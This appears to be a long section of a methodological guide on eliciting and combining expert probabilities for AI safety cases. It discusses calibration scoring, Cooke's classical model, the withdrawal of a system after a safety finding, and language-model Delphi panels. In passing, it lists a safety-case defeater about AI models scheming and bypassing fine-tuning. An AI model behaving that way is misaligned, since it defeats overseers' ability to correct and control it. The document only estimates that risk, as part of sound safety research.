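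O'Hagan does not think anyone can say which protocol is the most accurate. A proper test would assign many real experts to the protocols at random, ask about things within their expertise, and wait until the true answers are known. For the withdrawal claim, IDEA seems the best default because it lets experts question one another and leaves any remaining disagreement visible. SHELF suits a decision-maker who needs a single probability distribution and can hire an experienced facilitator. Delphi is the natural choice if the experts cannot meet, or if some would be afraid to voice doubts about the developer in front of people friendly to it.

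### Combining 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95

Under Delphi or IDEA, someone has to combine the final estimates into one number. If the three experts stay at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 after the discussion, their plain average is 0.75.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the three experts' odds are 1, 4 and 19. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 19, or about 4.24, which converts back to a probability of 4.24/5.24, or about 0.81.

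The plain average makes sense if the experts hold rival theories and the evaluator cannot tell which is right. For example, the chief executive may control the decision, as the governance specialist thinks, or the engineers may. If each expert has a one in three chance of having the right theory, the probability of timely withdrawal is 0.75. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts share a theory and the same evidence but weigh that evidence slightly differently, so that the differences between their answers can be treated as noise.

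The geometric method also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose the experts learn that the developer has passed a drill, and all agree that the pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80. The geometric method gives 0.83 whether the evaluator updates before or after combining the experts' answers. The plain average gives slightly different results depending on the order, 0.776 and 0.781. However, O'Hagan cites a proof by the statistician Simon French that no fixed formula can meet two reasonable consistency requirements at once.

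For a safety claim, the geometric method's more serious weakness is its sensitivity to extreme answers. If the engineer changed her answer from 0.95 to 0.999, the plain average would rise from 0.75 to 0.77, but the geometric result would rise from 0.81 to 0.94. If she answered 1, the result would be 1 whatever the others answered. An evaluator who suspects that someone on the panel is overconfident should use the plain average, or at least forbid answers of 0 and 1. The evaluator should choose the method before collecting the answers.

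Both methods average away differences between experts that are often worth keeping. For the hardest exercise in the SaferAI workshop, three experts gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the other two gave 38%. The average is 58%, which none of them believed. The first group thought that a model able to solve such exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that real malware development is too messy for isolated exercises to reveal much about it. These two positions are more useful to a decision-maker than the average because they show what further research would have to settle.

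Similarly, if the governance specialist's 0.50 depends on the suspension clause, the evaluator should report the panel's probability if the clause is valid and if it is not, then ask a lawyer whether it is valid. The evaluator should also report disagreement between experts when it affects the decision. If a regulator requires a probability of at least 0.70, an average of 0.75 passes, but only because the two experts who had not read the clause gave higher probabilities than the one who had.

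### Whether to split the question

The panel has already separated the question of whether the developer will withdraw the system from the question of how long that will take. It could also estimate separately how long managers take to decide and how long engineers take to switch the system off. Splitting a forecast helps most when there is good evidence for one of the parts. In his study of long-term illness, O'Hagan split the number of conditions among people over 85 in 2035 into the current rate, the size of the future population and the change in the rate. Data already existed for the first two, so the experts had to judge only the third. For the withdrawal claim, drills can measure how long it takes to switch the system off, so the experts can concentrate on the decision.

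Splitting a quantity into parts creates problems when the parts depend on each other. Suppose managers take either 4 or 20 hours to decide and engineers take either 3 or 10 hours to switch the system off, each with a 25% chance of the longer time. The developer misses the 24-hour deadline only if both are slow. If the two delays are independent, the chance of a miss is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. If the same dispute always slows both, it is 0.25. The experts would therefore have to judge how likely the engineers are to be slow if the managers were slow. O'Hagan considers this much harder than judging one quantity, and says there is essentially no research on which questions of this kind people answer most reliably.

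Small errors also build up. If withdrawal requires three things that each have a true probability of 0.90, the chance of all three is 0.73. An expert who puts each at 0.95 gets 0.86, so a five-point error in each part becomes a 13-point error in the total.

The list of parts that experts see can change their answer. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people gave probabilities to the reasons why a car might not start. People who saw three categories of reasons and a fourth for "all other problems" gave those three higher probabilities than people who saw them in a list of seven categories. People tend to spread probability across whatever categories they see. An evaluator who listed six possible causes of a late withdrawal would probably get a higher total probability of lateness than one who listed two, even if the longer list told the experts nothing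 new.

Elicitation is harder to manage when a risk model has many quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a later SaferAI project, splits a risk into steps that often involve tens of quantities and has experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. Twenty quantities would mean 100 estimates, each with an interval and two rounds of answers. The experts work through these over a longer period instead of in one meeting, which gives them more time but makes it harder to keep the whole risk model in mind.

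Asking experts for the overall probability as well as its components is a sensible safeguard. Williams, Wilson and Wilson did something similar when they calculated a proportion that their experts had not estimated directly and showed it to them. If it looked wrong, the software suggested which answers to reconsider. On the withdrawal question, if an expert's separate answers imply 0.55 but her overall estimate is 0.80, her answers contradict each other. The evaluator should ask her to resolve the contradiction and not assume that the more detailed answer is better.

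### Human panels on AI risk

Forecasts of whether a company will withdraw an AI system are rare, but several panels have estimated other AI risks. One of the largest panels, surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming an AI system could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test.

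Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it as of April 2025. In the later Active Site trial, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the laboratory tasks, about five times the actual rate. The first panel underestimated how well AI would do on a test, while the second, which had different members, overestimated how much AI would help people do laboratory work. An evaluator should expect similar errors with shutdown drills, where experts also have to judge how far success in a drill carries over to a real shutdown.

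The median can hide a wide range of opinion. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. At such low probabilities, the method of combining answers matters far more than it did for the withdrawal claim. For two experts who answer 0.005% and 1%, the plain average is 0.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.07%.

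*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the possible rise in yearly risk at 0.15% to 1.0% and compares this with estimates from a panel of six experts and five superforecasters. The panel's medians were similar, but its members were highly uncertain, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result of the laboratory trial and showed them one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers became much narrower. Because the forecasters received both kinds of information at once, nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from the trial result and how much from seeing the other forecasts. An evaluator who runs a panel on the withdrawal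 claim can separate the two effects by collecting estimates after the experts see new evidence and again after they see each other's answers.

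## Calibration and what it can show about rare events

The three experts on the panel gave the withdrawal claim probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and the evaluator wants to know whom to believe. Even an actual withdrawal would not settle this, because all three allowed for both outcomes. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, or agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. One forecast is not enough to judge calibration, so the evaluator needs a record of many.

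Calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones are separate skills, so a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose a developer promises to fix 20 security flaws by set dates and meets 12 of the deadlines. A forecaster who gave every deadline a 0.6 probability of being met is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't indicate which fixes will be late.

The Brier score measures both skills together. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

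$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score is "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It equals the forecaster's miscalibration, minus her separation of likely from unlikely events, plus a term for how hard the events were to predict. For the 20 deadlines, that last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

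| Forecasts for the 20 deadlines | Miscalibration | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for ten (nine met) and 0.3 for ten (three met) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 for the 12 met and 0.4 for the eight missed | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The last forecaster has the best score and the worst calibration. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) gives a similar example with two forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains on days given 45% or less and always rains on days given 55% or more. The calibrated forecaster has a Brier score of 0.168 and the other has 0.083, where lower is better. Cooke takes this as a reason not to judge experts by such scores. The objection goes a little too far, because anyone who knew the second forecaster's record could read 45% as "no rain" and predict very well.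 But the reader of a safety case usually has one number and no record to correct it with, so calibration matters more there.

### How well calibrated experts are

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the psychology of judgement for people who assess safety-critical systems, and found a good deal of overconfidence. In a 1976 experiment, expert engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% limits of both. Physicists have repeatedly corrected accepted physical constants by more than the previously stated uncertainty. In another study, software engineers believed that they found more bugs by testing a program than by reading its code, but according to the experimental log they found more by reading.

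Much of this research used students or other non-specialists, and psychologists disagree about how far it applies to experts at work. Strigini describes Gerd Gigerenzer's more optimistic view that people reason fairly well about counts but badly about the probability of a single event. A facilitator can therefore ask the panel to imagine 100 developers like this one, each with a signed finding, and to say how many would withdraw in time. Strigini doubts that such rewording removes every bias, since memorable cases also distort people's sense of how often things happen.

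Strigini's account of how someone becomes an expert at this kind of judgement is more useful for the withdrawal claim. An expert must have seen a large and fair sample of similar problems, learned the right answers, and had evidence that bears on those answers. An operations engineer who has watched hundreds of cloud outages begin and end may meet these conditions for outages, but nobody meets them for emergency withdrawals of frontier AI systems. Strigini also points out that expertise supports pessimism better than optimism when the required reliability is very high. An expert who doubts that a system will be that reliable may have seen similar systems fail, but an expert who is sure it will be would need to have watched many systems succeed for a long time. By the same reasoning, a governance specialist who has seen boards stall has better grounds for her doubts than anyone could have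 for a probability of 0.99.

Recognised experts are not necessarily well calibrated. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports on 33 studies in which analysts tested experts with questions from their own fields. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that their stated uncertainty was compatible with the true answers.

In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980, training improved people's calibration considerably. Participants gave probabilities for 200 answers in each session and then received detailed feedback. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An hour of practice before the panel meets therefore seems worthwhile, but doing well in practice is weak evidence that an expert will be calibrated about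 how executives act under pressure.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the classical model to measure experts' calibration and weight their answers accordingly. The analyst first writes about ten test questions from the experts' field. The experts must not know the answers, and the analyst must either know them or learn them soon afterwards. For this panel, the questions could be about how many hours past service shutdowns took. Each expert gives three values for each question: a low value that she thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

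These values create four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Write *p* for these expected shares, *s* for the shares the analyst observes, and *N* for the number of questions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch as

$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's stated uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the answers.

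An expert could avoid most surprises by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It measures how concentrated her answers are compared with a flat distribution over a range that covers every expert's answers. Doubling the score roughly means halving the distance between her lowest and highest values. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

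Here are invented results for the three panellists on ten test questions, before any cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight | Probability of timely withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance specialist | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Incident responder | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Operations engineer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 0.95 |

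The weighted average is 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the plain average. The engineer has the highest information score but almost no influence, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Cooke intended this so that an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by sounding precise.

With only ten questions, the incident responder's calibration score of 0.10 would pass the 5% threshold that statisticians commonly use, even though her 90% ranges missed the truth four times out of ten. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because experts' time is limited. Such differences are common, however. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the best and worst calibration scores in each of the 33 studies and found that the geometric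 mean of the ratios between them was 890,000.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem for the withdrawal claim. The ten questions are about how many hours a shutdown took, but the panel disagrees mostly about whether managers would order one. An engineer who is overconfident about shutdown times may not be overconfident about what managers would do. In an early study by Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs, experts' results on general-knowledge questions did not predict their results in their own field, which is why the classical model uses questions from that field. For the withdrawal claim, even questions from the engineer's field may be too unlike the question of what managers would decide.

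### Whether the weights help on new questions

Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them makes the weights look better than they are. On that test, they beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. Clemen (2008), in *Comments*, asked whether the method would still do well on questions not used to set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to be honest about each quantity.

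To answer the first question, Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked the weighted forecast against the answer he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied with a different test, using 13 studies with at least 16 questions each. He set the weights on one half of each study's questions, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of these 26 comparisons. He put the probability of a result this good by chance at 0.0012, but the binomial formula gives about 0.005, and even that figure assumes the two comparisons from each study are independent.

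Cooke also argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast should be 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the forecast gives that head a probability of 0.32. The weighted forecast therefore looks bad on every toss, although all ten tosses together would have given the right weights. This is a good argument against Clemen's test, but it doesn't show that performance weights work.

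Later comparisons mostly favour performance weights. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng removed one question at a time and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to the 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26, although their typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.4 on new ones.

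The combined score multiplies calibration by information, and the weighted forecasts score higher because they are more informative. On new questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts, but their calibration score was about 25% lower. This difference in calibration is small compared with the differences between individual experts. Still, someone approving a safety case should care more about misplaced confidence than about an unnecessarily wide range, and might reasonably prefer equal weights given the same evidence.

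The dispute continues. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe published a critical evaluation in 2015, and Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had not used the public data on expert performance. Much of the evidence for the model comes from Cooke and his co-authors, who score it by its own measures. Colson and Cooke also found that the model gains most when the panel includes at least one well-calibrated expert, and a panel of three or four people may not have one. For the withdrawal claim, an evaluator should start from equal weights and, if good test questions exist, report the performance-weighted result as well, because a gap like the one between 0.75 and 0.56 is useful to know about whichever figure is better.

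### How many withdrawals a high probability would need

Test questions are only a substitute for what an evaluator would want, a long list of serious findings with the developer's response to each. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 38 had a failure and about 22 of those led to a finding. If a panel had made a forecast for every developer, about 978 of the forecasts would never resolve.

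High probabilities need an especially long record. Suppose a developer claims that it would withdraw in time with probability at least 0.99, and every withdrawal so far has been on time. If the true probability were only 0.99, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. To support the claim at 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

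So it takes 299 successes and no failures. A developer whose true probability of success was below 0.99 would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The table gives the corresponding numbers for other probabilities, including 0.993, which a single claim might need to reach if a safety case depends on several.

| Claimed probability of timely withdrawal | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
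|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.993 | 427 | 676 |

The public record contains five voluntary withdrawals by developers in about ten years, several of them late. At that rate, collecting 299 cases would take about 600 years. Withdrawals have become more frequent recently, but even at ten a year it would take three decades, and by then the companies and their systems would have changed too much to count as one group. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the same chief executive made 50 of the decisions, they would provide less evidence than 50 decisions by different people.

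Calibration can get round this by pooling different kinds of event, but only if the panel is equally reliable about each kind. Under that assumption, a panel could show that its 99% forecasts deserve trust by making 299 of them, on any subject, and being right every time. A perfect record on server repairs would then support a forecast of 0.99 for a withdrawal. The arithmetic does not establish that the panel is equally reliable about both.

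Evidence for a probability of 0.80 is easier to get. Fourteen timely responses would be enough, and an industry that recorded its serious findings might collect that many within a few years. An evaluator who can choose how to write the safety case should therefore avoid making it depend on a probability of 0.99 for a decision that hardly ever occurs.

### Forecasts that do resolve

The simplest partial remedy is to score the panel on related events that happen often. The experts could forecast whether the developer will finish its next drill within four hours, release a promised security patch on time, or disable a faulty feature within a day of a minor incident. A year might produce dozens of results. These would show which experts understand how the company works and give the panel some of the feedback Strigini considers necessary for expertise.

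This approach assumes that someone who is calibrated about routine events is also calibrated about the rare one. But most routine events, such as drills, are weak evidence of the developer's willingness to act, so a forecaster could predict them well while knowing nothing about that willingness. The evaluator can partly test this assumption by sorting the events by how much acting disrupted the developer's business. Suppose an expert gave a 0.9 probability that the developer would act on time in each of 60 cases. The developer did so in 36 of the 40 cases where acting caused almost no disruption, but in only 14 of the 20 where it delayed a product. The overall rate of 83% looks tolerable, but the expert was exactly right about the first group, at 90%, and badly overconfident about the second, at 70%. A full withdrawal would be more disruptive than any of these cases, so the evaluator should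 expect her error there to be at least as large, though 20 cases are too few to estimate its size.

### Questions that are void if nothing goes wrong

An evaluator can also ask the question of interest directly and score the answer only if the question's condition is met. The forecaster states the probability that the developer withdraws in time if it receives a finding. If no finding arrives by the end of the year, the question is void. Honest answers remain the best strategy under the Brier score as long as the forecaster cannot influence whether a finding arrives, because only the cases in which one arrives affect the score.

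But she has little reason to think hard. Suppose careful research would lead her to 0.80, but she answers 0.95 without doing any. If the question resolves, her expected Brier score is worse by the square of the difference, or 0.0225. With a 2.2% chance of a finding, as in the example of 1,000 developers, her expected loss is only about 0.0005. A sponsor could restore the incentive by multiplying the prize by 45, but a larger prize would not resolve more questions.

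Using the few resolved cases to judge the other forecasts assumes that those cases are typical. They probably aren't, because well-run developers are likely to find more of their own failures.

Conditional questions also mislead people who want to know about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses forecasts of COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when the epidemic is bad. Similarly, an evaluator might ask for the probability of timely withdrawal if the developer has an independent shutdown authority and if it does not. The difference between the answers would overstate the authority's effect if cautious developers are more likely to set one up. Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to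 assume that the change happens immediately and everything else stays the same. That is the right question for a developer deciding whether to create the authority, but the answers can't be scored because nobody can observe both outcomes.

### Rewarding forecasts of other forecasts

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions of this kind. An organiser divides good forecasters into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If forecasters expect the other team to try to answer correctly, the best way to predict its median is to try to answer correctly too.

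Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, there were 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. The Brier group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and the reciprocal group for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters. Prizes in the control group were drawn at random. The researchers standardised the errors in people's median forecasts so that lower numbers are better. The median result was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. When the researchers compared the whole range of each forecast instead of only its median, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

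This is good evidence that people try about as hard to predict a respected panel as to predict the facts. It is much weaker evidence about withdrawals, because anyone could look up recent oil prices or case counts and expect the superforecasters to do the same. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores where feedback is slow, which seems a suitable use for them.

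Private information is a particular problem for a small panel. If the governance specialist alone has read the suspension clause in the emergency protocol, she will match the other team's forecast better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the clause, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. With four people, it is 66%. An evaluator with a small panel should therefore add every document to the shared dossier before forecasting starts.

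A dossier cannot remove a bias that both teams share. If everyone trusts the developer too much, the forecaster who predicts that trust most accurately wins. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. Those records come from questions about elections, economic output and pandemics, so the method still assumes that people who do well on these questions can also predict what executives will do when a withdrawal would cost the developer most of its revenue.

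## Language models as the expert panel

Recruiting human experts takes weeks, and a large safety case could contain dozens of claims that need a panel. Barrett and colleagues had neither the time nor the access to recruit any, so they had a language model play every expert in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now badly out of date. Later studies have run similar panels on much stronger models, but several weaknesses of the original study come from its design, so a better model would not remove them.

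### Fifty experts from one model

The panel had 50 members, each a separate instance of GPT-4o-mini told to play a role, such as a macroeconomist, a regulatory policy analyst or a technology futurist. There were 40 roles, so ten appeared twice. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.5. The answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2, but varying the temperature between 1 and 1.75 made little difference.

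In each round, every instance read a description of an event and gave a probability that it would happen by a stated date. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise every instance received a summary of the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final estimate was a weighted average, in which each instance's weight was 1 divided by the standard deviation of its own answers across the rounds, so instances with more stable answers had more influence.

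Barrett and colleagues meant these weights to favour stable and credible experts, but an expert can be stable without being credible. Suppose two instances start at 0.95 on the withdrawal claim, and the summary then mentions the suspension clause in the emergency protocol. One instance ignores the clause and answers 0.95, 0.94 and 0.95 over three rounds. The other accounts for it and answers 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70. Their standard deviations are about 0.005 and 0.108, so the first instance gets about 23 times the weight. Weighting their last answers this way gives 0.94, while a plain average gives about 0.83. Delphi has several rounds so that experts can learn from one another, but this formula gives less weight to experts who change their answers as they learn.

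### The test on 100 resolved questions

To check the method, the researchers gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The questions dated from after 1 December 2023 and had since resolved. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so it should not have contained the answers. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the Metaculus crowd.

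Barrett and colleagues think the comparison was unfair to their panel, because the crowd's final forecasts could use more than six months of later news. But later news mainly helps a forecaster tell likely events from unlikely ones, and calibration doesn't measure that ability. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the crowd, and cautious answers can be well calibrated without being informative. Brier scores would be a better basis for comparison.

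One hundred questions are also too few to measure calibration precisely. Dividing them evenly into ten groups by probability leaves ten questions in each. In a group whose true probability is 70%, the observed frequency would typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points by chance alone.

The instances disagreed more on questions the panel got wrong. The paper calls this a "strong tendency", with a *p*-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If there were no real link, a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time. The researchers suggest that when the training data contain few reliable patterns, the instances draw on different fragments of what the model has learned. A more mundane explanation is that answers near 50% can vary more than answers near 5% and are also wrong more often. The link could then appear even if disagreement provided no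 information beyond the probability itself.

Many of the largest differences between the panel and the crowd were on questions about politics or organisations, where the outcome depended on strategic decisions and fast-changing information. Whether executives withdraw a system in an emergency is such a question.

### Estimates for the defeaters

The researchers then ran the panel ten times on each of eight defeaters from the cyber safety case template. The panel gave a probability of 67% ± 6% to "Developers are disincentivized from shutdowns", 71% ± 6% to cyber risks outpacing monitoring, and 19% ± 5% to models scheming and bypassing fine-tuning. Its estimates for the seven defeaters other than scheming were all between 62% and 73%.

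The figure after the ± is the standard deviation over the ten runs, so it measures how much the answer varies between runs, not how far it is from the truth. If GPT-4o-mini overestimates a risk by 30 points, it will probably do so in all ten runs. The 95% intervals in the Metaculus test have a similar problem, because the researchers calculated them as if each probability rested on ten observations. If they had assumed 100, the intervals would have been about a third as wide, with no more evidence behind them.

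The Metaculus test is also weak evidence of how well the panel judges the defeaters, because a Metaculus question has a date and rules for deciding the answer, and most of the defeaters have neither. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true because of the word "may", yet the panel gave it 69%. No event will settle whether developers are "disincentivized", so the panel's 67% for that claim is not the chance that executives will refuse to act. The numbers might mostly reflect how plausible each sentence sounds, which would explain why seven very different defeaters got nearly the same probability.

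Barrett and colleagues note that the prompt could include the supporting evidence for a claim like the withdrawal claim, which the panel never assessed. That would at least give the panel something specific to base its estimate on.

### Shared mistakes

Averaging many answers cancels errors only if the errors differ. Suppose each of *n* experts has a typical error of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

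$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If 50 experts each have a typical error of 15 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 13 points, and it would still be about 13 with a thousand experts. The 0.8 is invented, but instances of one model have the same training and so probably share many mistakes.

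To measure how much the roles matter, Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran Delphi panels of five simulated security specialists on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.1. In the first round, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the instances saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models. By contrast, the stopping rule in the GPT-4o-mini panel keeps the discussion going until the spread is small.

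Evidence from forecasting tournaments also favours combining different models over assigning different roles. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that two small experiments with multiple personalities found little or no improvement. It rates the evidence for combining three to seven forecasts from different model families as strong.

### Model forecasting in late 2026

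Models now forecast far better than they did when GPT-4o-mini was current. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark consisting only of unresolved questions, on which the best models did worse than superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

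"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data do not show a difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

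A more important problem for the withdrawal claim is that some ForecastBench questions come with a prediction market price, which a model can copy. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after correction for the number of tests. There is no market on whether a particular developer would follow its emergency protocol, so a model would have no price to copy.

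In Metaculus's own comparisons, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. As of May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals were still ahead of every individual bot, and a straight-line projection showed simple bots overtaking them around June 2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies had cautioned in August, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), that these tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

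Results on old questions deserve more suspicion because the answers can leak into the test. A model may have read about an outcome during training or may find a search result with the wrong date. Telling it to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. The review also discusses *AIA Forecaster* (2025), whose system scored 0.108 on resolved questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and their live test of 64 questions was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. The GPT-4o-mini panel was less exposed to leaks because it relied on its training data alone.

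### Simulated and human experts on the same risks

Risk modellers are interested in simulated experts mainly because human ones are scarce. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but said that very few know both AI and the field at risk. They suggested using simulated experts to replace or supplement human ones, provided the simulated experts follow a structured process such as Delphi.

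In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack with those of five simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also varied less than the humans. Some of the humans made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

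Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's earlier malware workshop with simulated experts. In the original workshop, the estimates of two groups of human experts had differed by about 17 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried group by only 5 points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 13. Matching one group doesn't show that a panel is accurate, because the two groups disagreed about what can be learned from hacking exercises, and the group it matches may be wrong. Human experts can also be badly wrong together, as they were in their forecasts for the Active Site laboratory trial.

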